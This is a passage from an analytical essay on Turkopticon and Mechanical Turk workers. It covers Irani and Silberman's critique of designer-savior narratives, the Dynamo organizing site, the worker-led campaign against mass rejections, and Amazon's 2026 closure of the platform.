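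The biggest gains may come at the next step, when investors value the company. They often estimate a company's worth as a multiple of its revenue, and they use a higher multiple for software companies than for labor companies. Suppose, for illustration, that they value a translation agency at its annual revenue and a software company at six times that. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would then be worth $2 million as an agency and $12 million as a software company, even with the same Turkers doing the same work. In *Difference Work*, an interview with Monika Sengul-Jones, Irani explains that investors expect a technology company to increase its profits without a matching increase in operating costs. A start-up that depends on people therefore has a reason not to mention them in its pitch.

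Irani had seen something similar at Google, where workers in India checked advertisements for links to pornography or alcohol. Her job was to design the screen that told advertisers about the check without revealing that people did it. She thinks customers probably credited a clever algorithm, which was good for Google's stock price.

Irani is more hopeful about visibility in the interview than she and Silberman are in the 2016 paper. She recalls sitting on a panel with the chief executive of a crowdsourcing company, who wrote "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. She concluded that controversy could weaken his pitch to investors, and that workers could therefore affect a company's finances by showing that they were organized. A private note is weak evidence, but the idea helps explain what kind of visibility might work. Investors who learn that Turkers are organized have a possible cost to consider,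 while those who learn only that Turkers are resourceful may think the company has found a bargain.

### What Irani and Silberman ask of researchers

Many HCI researchers already practiced reflexivity, examining how their own values and background shaped their work. Irani and Silberman want them to also examine how others perceive and fund designers. A researcher can be modest about design and still attract grants and headlines because governments and investors expect designers to create new markets.

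Irani and Silberman take their strategy for change from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian political theorist. Gramsci argued that unjust economic arrangements last partly because schools, churches and clubs make them seem like common sense. He advised activists to find the "good sense" in what people already do and build on it. Irani and Silberman see good sense in the Turkers' mutual aid. Researchers teach courses, run hackathons and talk to journalists, so they can tell stories about technology in which moderation and repair matter as much as invention. The pair changed how they dealt with the press and conferences accordingly.

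Irani and Silberman don't explain how a new common sense would reach the people who set pay. A student who learns to respect forum moderators may later join a start-up and still need ten thousand photographs labeled on a small budget. They do not claim that stories can replace other kinds of pressure. They quote the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, who write that people can sometimes achieve more as citizens, through protests and boycotts, than as designers.

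### How strong the evidence is

The paper draws on six years of participant observation, which was a good way to learn about things like Miku's mirror but is weaker support for general claims about the press. Irani and Silberman say all the articles told the savior story, but they quote only six headlines and do not explain how they compared the texts. A systematic comparison would have been easy with just 15 articles. Of the six headlines, only "Union 2.0" presents the plug-in as a remedy. Three are about exploitation, such as "Mechanical Turk: Amazon's New Underclass", and the other two raise general questions about welfare and technology. The claim may still be right, since headlines are a poor guide to articles.

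Irani and Silberman also cite one source loosely. They credit John Vines and others with observing that journalists seized on Turkopticon as a solution when it was really a symptom of a problem. But in *HCI in the press*, Vines, Thieme and colleagues (2013) studied coverage of three other projects, on subjects such as digital banking and sustainability, and presented their results before the Verge article appeared. They did find, from online comments, that news coverage affected how the public interpreted research, but the point about Turkopticon seems to be Irani and Silberman's own.

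Nobody measured the effect Milland described. Milland ran a large forum and was well placed to notice newcomers with low expectations. But Amazon was also advertising the platform, and many requesters would have come anyway. To separate the effect of press coverage from that of Amazon's advertising, someone would need to compare the number of new requesters, and what they paid, before and after a prominent article.

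It is also unclear how many Turkers shared these objections. *Voices of Workers* (2022), a study of why worker-centered approaches to crowd work are difficult, draws on Irani and Silberman's observation that disunity on the forums made it hard for workers to speak collectively. Turkers disagreed even about a minimum wage, though the sweatshop stories might suggest that they all wanted one. For *Design Activism for Minimum Wage Crowd Work* (2017), Mankar, Shah and Lease posted a dummy task telling Turkers that they could not do it because it paid less than their local minimum wage, and invited comments. Among those with an opinion, two-thirds of Indians favored such a rule and two-thirds of Americans opposed it, probably because the American minimum is higher and the rule would have shut Americans out of more tasks.

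Irani has since widened the criticism, reporting in her 2025 chapter that the Turkers she organizes with are often frustrated when social scientists and other self-appointed experts speak for them. The 2016 paper is open to the same objection, since in it two academics relayed Turkers' complaints to a research conference. They did at least name Milland and clickhappier, and cited clickhappier's analysis as they would a scholar's.

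### Designers' status and Amazon's power

Amazon's bargaining power probably explains more about Turkers' working conditions than designers' status does. Amazon wrote the agreement that let requesters keep rejected work, and it had more workers than it had work for them. A Turker whose work was unfairly rejected would have had no better chance of appeal if journalists had praised forum moderators instead of designers.

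After 2019, Turkers led the project and spoke for themselves, yet Irani writes that a three-year campaign against mass rejections won meetings with Amazon but no concrete action. She also notes that American antitrust law can treat independent contractors who bargain together as companies fixing prices. Turkers would face this legal problem regardless of how the press described them.

The status of designers better explains who received the credit, the invitations and the purchase offer. It may also have made things easier for Amazon, because people who believe that clever designers have solved a problem have less reason to press the company that caused it. Irani and Silberman report that when people asked the executives in charge of Mechanical Turk why they did not fix it, they answered that "the community" handled the problems, and pointed to Turkopticon among others.

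Later researchers have used both papers. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences*, a 2023 study of gig workers' well-being, calls Turkopticon "the pioneering piece" among tools for resisting management by algorithm. Researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 are more doubtful about what such tools can do. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of people who design tasks for crowd workers, includes a warning that design fixes must not distract from unequal power and the lack of enforceable labor protections.

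In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) reviewed HCI research on labor, including work on the ethics of "positioning designers as saviors". They argue that designers who rely only on workers' accounts tend to treat the results of a problem and miss its causes. For example, a tool that records unpaid hours is useful, but it leaves in place whatever allowed those hours to go unpaid. The criticism fits Turkopticon, whose four scores came from workers' complaints. It warned Turkers about unfair requesters but did not change the rules on rejection. Qin and Cheon also want researchers who study invisible labor to examine how companies profit from it, much as Irani and Silberman did with the translation example.

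In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), Reiber, Kim and colleagues studied union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and found that employers used ordinary workplace software, such as scheduling systems and internal messaging, against organizers. They conclude that attempts to design tools for organizing in such workplaces are "likely doomed to fail". They also cite a 2022 paper by Wolf, Asad and Dombrowski, who found that none of the design projects meant to help workers with wage theft had succeeded.

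That verdict is too harsh for Turkopticon if success means helping a Turker avoid a bad requester. Reiber and colleagues left platform workers out of their cases, and they credit Turkopticon with helping to correct an imbalance of information. The extension also ran in workers' own browsers, where Amazon had less control than an employer has over its scheduling software. The researchers' pessimism does fit what happened if success means getting Amazon to change its rules on rejection.

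## From a tool run by academics to an organization run by workers

Before the savior stories, Irani and Silberman had treated any publicity as a sign of impact. Afterward, they began describing Turkopticon as one small part of a network of worker-run forums, and refused to help with a story unless the journalist also spoke to Turkers.

They could set this condition because journalists wanted to interview the designers. A forum moderator making the same demand would have had less leverage, so the tactic relied on the status the pair objected to. They do not say how many journalists agreed or whether the articles improved.

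Conferences were harder to open to Turkers, because attending one in HCI cost $500 or more and speaking required an accepted paper or panel. Several researchers pooled their money so that a Turker from Toronto, who also moderated a forum, could attend CHI, the field's main conference, in 2014. Scott Klemmer, who taught an online course on interaction design, invited Irani and Silberman to speak as experts on the ethical use of Mechanical Turk. They referred him to Turkers instead, and Rochelle LaPlante, a moderator of the forum MTurkGrind, agreed to speak. Irani and Silberman also encouraged Turkers to publish, and cited them as authors rather than quoting them as data.

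These changes let some Turkers be heard by the people who designed tasks and studied crowd work, but did not give workers a way to contest a rejection. Many workers would have to pressure Amazon together to get one.

### Dynamo

Irani also worked with researchers at Stanford and two Turkers, Kristy Milland and clickhappier, on a website where workers could plan joint action. The team spent more than a year on the workers' forums and spoke with over 100 Turkers, as Salehi, Irani and colleagues report in *We Are Dynamo* (2015). The forums worked well for efforts that people could join separately and that nobody opposed, such as one forum's collection of about $200 to give a struggling family a Christmas, but badly when Turkers had to agree on something first.

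Some Turkers feared that Amazon or requesters would blacklist them as agitators. They also expected explosive arguments, which they called "mega-drama", because members of different forums disagreed about what made a good worker. The fear of retaliation had some basis. In her 2025 chapter, Irani quotes a Turker who knew of a requester finding a reviewer's real name and threatening to send the local authorities after her.

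The website, called Dynamo, let Turkers talk under random screen names such as "light_dragonfly". To join, a Turker accepted a special HIT, open only to people with more than 100 approved tasks, and received a one-time registration code. Dynamo kept no record of which worker had opened which account. The random names also made it easier for members of rival forums to talk to one another.

Anyone with an account could propose an idea in up to 140 characters, and others voted it up or down. An idea became a campaign if it had at least 25 upvotes and more upvotes than downvotes. In the first six months, 470 Turkers registered, about 1% of the roughly 50,000 workers whom researchers and requesters considered active, though the team was looking for small, motivated groups rather than mass membership. The Turkers discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns.

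The first campaign grew out of the economists' experiment with fake reviews. Turkopticon's users and maintainers suggested writing ethical guidelines for academic requesters on matters such as fair pay and privacy. After a burst of anger, work on the draft nearly stopped, until one Turker spent 20 hours finishing it. By the time of the paper, 171 Turkers and 45 researchers had signed the 23-page document.

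In the second campaign, which Milland organized, Turkers wrote to Jeff Bezos to show that they were human beings who deserved respect and fair treatment. It began in October 2014 with 50 upvotes, but after weeks of discussion only six people had submitted letters. The researchers asked a journalist for advice and set a deadline, and interest revived. Activity picked up again after The Guardian published an article, and 21 Turkers eventually posted their letters publicly. Irani and Silberman value the coverage because Turkers appeared in it as organizers, but the campaign still needed help from academics who knew journalists.

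The letters won publicity, which was their main aim. One organizer also reported getting a personal reply and action on a request. The paper does not say what the request was, and it reports no change in Amazon's rules.

Salehi and colleagues describe two ways campaigns failed. They could stall, when nobody took the next step, or run into friction, when criticism drove people away. Avoiding one often caused the other. For example, when the researchers drafted missing text to get the guidelines moving, several Turkers objected that it restricted what workers could do. The researchers set deadlines for arguments, turned general complaints into specific proposals and offered to undo their own changes. They conclude that software could not have done this work, because it required knowing the people involved and having their trust.

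The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers helped both campaigns, so there is no way to tell how far Turkers would have got without them. Unlike the Turkopticon extension, Dynamo also depended on Amazon for its method of verifying workers, which Amazon later disabled.

### Who controlled Turkopticon

On Dynamo, only Niloufar Salehi could edit locked pages. Turkopticon had the same problem on a larger scale. Silberman and Irani admitted in 2016 that most platforms, including their own, worked to some extent like "autocratic governments", with a few technical people controlling design and policy. The two had social power over users whether they wanted it or not, because they had written the review form, run the server, and decided whether to remove the post that exposed a graduate student to threats.

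They proposed worker ownership, outside audits and independent review systems for other platforms, each of which would have shared power differently. A cooperative, for example, would have to cover its costs but not maximize profit, so it would have less reason to favor requesters over workers. They thought the quickest step might be for governments, labor organizations or foundations to fund existing forums and tools.

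In his dissertation, Silberman argued that platforms should treat people who live on the income they earn there as central stakeholders, alongside customers and shareholders, and set up formal ways to consult them, though a platform can consult workers and still ignore them. Silberman and Irani recognized that good software alone would not make a platform democratic and that much depended on the organization running it. They could give up control of Turkopticon, even though they had no power to pass a law or make Amazon share its data.

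### The handover to workers

The handover seems to have started as a plan to wind the tool down. In *Sunsetting/archiving projects*, a January 2019 message to a mailing list about maintenance, Irani wrote that she was seeking money for an organizer to "responsibly sunset Turkopticon". The grant she later found was for a project on "re-organizing" it.

In her 2025 chapter, Irani explains why she wanted a change. After ten years of shared reviews, no organized struggle had emerged. Amazon had left Turkopticon and the forums to look after Turkers, volunteers were burning out, and the rules that caused the harm had not changed. Irani was also tired of Amazon exploiting her own unpaid work.

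The Dynamo research suggests why the reviews did not lead to more collective action. A Turker could read a warning and skip a task without speaking to anyone, but a campaign required people to agree on a demand and take risks for it. The ethical guidelines are a partial exception because Turkopticon's users helped start them, though the economists' experiment had just given those users an unusually clear common grievance.

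Irani invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops on its future. Forty workers took part, a tiny share of the thousands who had written reviews, although many of those reviewers had probably left Mechanical Turk by then. Several of the forty formed a committee with Irani and other allies. They decided to spend the grant on training Turkers and allies as organizers instead of hiring an outside organizer, because Turkers knew best how their scattered workforce operated. Only Turkers could vote on key decisions.

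The committee's members lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Venezuela. They agreed not to help one group of workers at another's expense, and adopted the goal of making Mechanical Turk "a good job". They also moved the website from the university's servers to servers they controlled.

Running the software was harder. Irani first recruited two Turkers to learn web programming from a computer science student. They soon found that Turkopticon relied on many layers of software, from the browser to the server's operating system, that took years to master. Irani then paid two undergraduates to try rebuilding it with ready-made products. Cheap publishing tools such as WordPress were mostly suited to selling goods or content, and Airtable, a flexible online database, cost too much.

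The committee eventually found volunteer engineers, including members of the activist group Tech Workers Coalition. The engineers maintained the code and took direction from the Turkers. This reversed the usual arrangement on Mechanical Turk, where programmers gave instructions and Turkers carried them out.

Under this solution, the Turkers could decide what Turkopticon should do, but they still needed volunteer engineers to program it. They also needed money, because they earned nothing during the hours they spent organizing. The committee asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations so that it would depend less on grants. Workers led the organization, but it was not entirely independent of academics, since Irani continued to help with fundraising and publications.

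The committee put off deciding whether to become a union, a worker center or something else. Turkers disagreed about unions, and American antitrust law made collective bargaining by contractors risky. Irani argues that organizers should start with the problems people want to solve and the ways they already cooperate, and let the form of the organization develop from there.

### The campaign against mass rejections

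In 2020 the committee surveyed Turkers about what to tackle first. The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that mass rejections were unfair, though Irani does not say how many people answered. The organizers chose this issue because it united workers. They left minimum pay for later, when Turkers might trust one another enough to discuss it.

The committee published a petition in 2021, after consulting workers on several forums and some sympathetic requesters. The committee asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could affect a worker's approval rating when a requester rejected everything, and suggested a limit of ten a day. Requesters could still refuse to pay for work they rejected beyond that limit. The organizers argued that this would help new requesters too, because Turkers would be less afraid to work for them.

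The invented newcomer had 198 approvals out of 200. Under the cap, if a requester rejected 80 of the newcomer's tasks in one day, only ten would count, and the rating would fall to 198 out of 210, or about 94%, instead of 71%. Getting back to 95%, a threshold that requesters could set, would take 30 approvals in a row instead of 1,360.

The demand was modest, since the newcomer would still lose the pay for all 80 tasks. A requester could also get around the daily limit and do the full damage by spreading the rejections over eight days.

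The organizers collected a few thousand signatures and met with Amazon. Krista Pawloski, one of the lead organizers, described their last meeting on a 2023 podcast that Irani quotes. The organizers brought a Turker whose rating had fallen so far after a mass rejection that she could no longer work on the platform. According to Pawloski, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records.

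In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected the work on all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Six months later, the organizers report, Amazon's representatives acknowledged that the company had wrongly rejected the work after a coding error in the task. But Amazon refused to compensate the workers for their lost pay or damaged ratings. The lost pay came to only about $700, so cost alone hardly explains the refusal. Amazon may have wanted to avoid a precedent, since its agreement with users kept it out of disputes over payment. One representative asked the organizers whether they knew the new name AI Insights was using.

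These accounts come from the organizers, and Irani does not include Amazon's version. She acknowledges that the campaigns have not achieved their demands, but thinks they strengthened the workers' relationships and taught them how Amazon operated.

Krystal Kauffman, then the lead organizer, was more positive in a May 2024 newsletter that Irani also quotes. She reported a working relationship with Amazon and a system for getting mistakenly suspended accounts reinstated. Pawloski writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article for the magazine In These Times, that by October 2026 the organizers had helped more than 1,000 Turkers fix such suspensions.

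Kauffman's and Irani's assessments are compatible. Amazon was willing to correct individual mistakes, which mattered a great deal to people who had lost their income, but it kept the rule that made mass rejections so harmful. Having workers in charge changed who met with Amazon but gave workers no way to impose consequences on the company when it refused.

Some of the organizers' work also resembled the unpaid repairs that had exhausted Irani. Kauffman wrote that they sent Amazon a weekly report on bad requesters and helped requesters with account problems. Both services were useful to Amazon. The main difference was that Turkers now decided whether to do this work and raised money to pay the organizers for their time.

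### Beyond Mechanical Turk

Turkers had also begun to speak for themselves where academics used to do so. In June 2023 they and academic collaborators published Turkopticon's *Managed by code*, a report on workers' problems with the platform, and the report named Kauffman as the contact for questions. Irani says that organizers also spoke at research conferences such as NeurIPS, a major machine learning meeting. This went further than recommending Turkers to journalists, as the founders had done earlier, because the organizers could draw on surveys and meetings with other workers.

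By 2024, Mechanical Turk was no longer the main place where people labeled data for AI, and many Turkers also worked on other platforms. The committee decided to support all data workers while continuing to press Amazon. Its organizers joined the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers in several countries study their own conditions. The Distributed AI Research Institute supports the project.

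Mechanical Turk itself was shrinking. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports Pawloski's view that Amazon had put fewer resources into the platform as rivals appeared. Amazon stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, and about four weeks later announced that it would close the platform on September 30. In its notice, Amazon said only that the decision followed "an assessment".

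According to Kauffman, only a fraction of users saw the first announcement, a yellow banner on the site. Amazon emailed users two days after the news broke, but most of the workers she encountered had heard from one another through groups and forums, the networks that Irani and Silberman had wanted journalists to notice.

The closure removed the task list that the Turkopticon extension was built to annotate. Even if Amazon had agreed to cap rejections, the cap would have lasted about five years at most. The organization depended less on Amazon than the extension did. Pawloski writes that it helped Turkers with payments and suspensions until the closure and had already begun supporting workers on competing platforms. Those workers answer to several companies with separate rules, so organizers can no longer focus only on Amazon.
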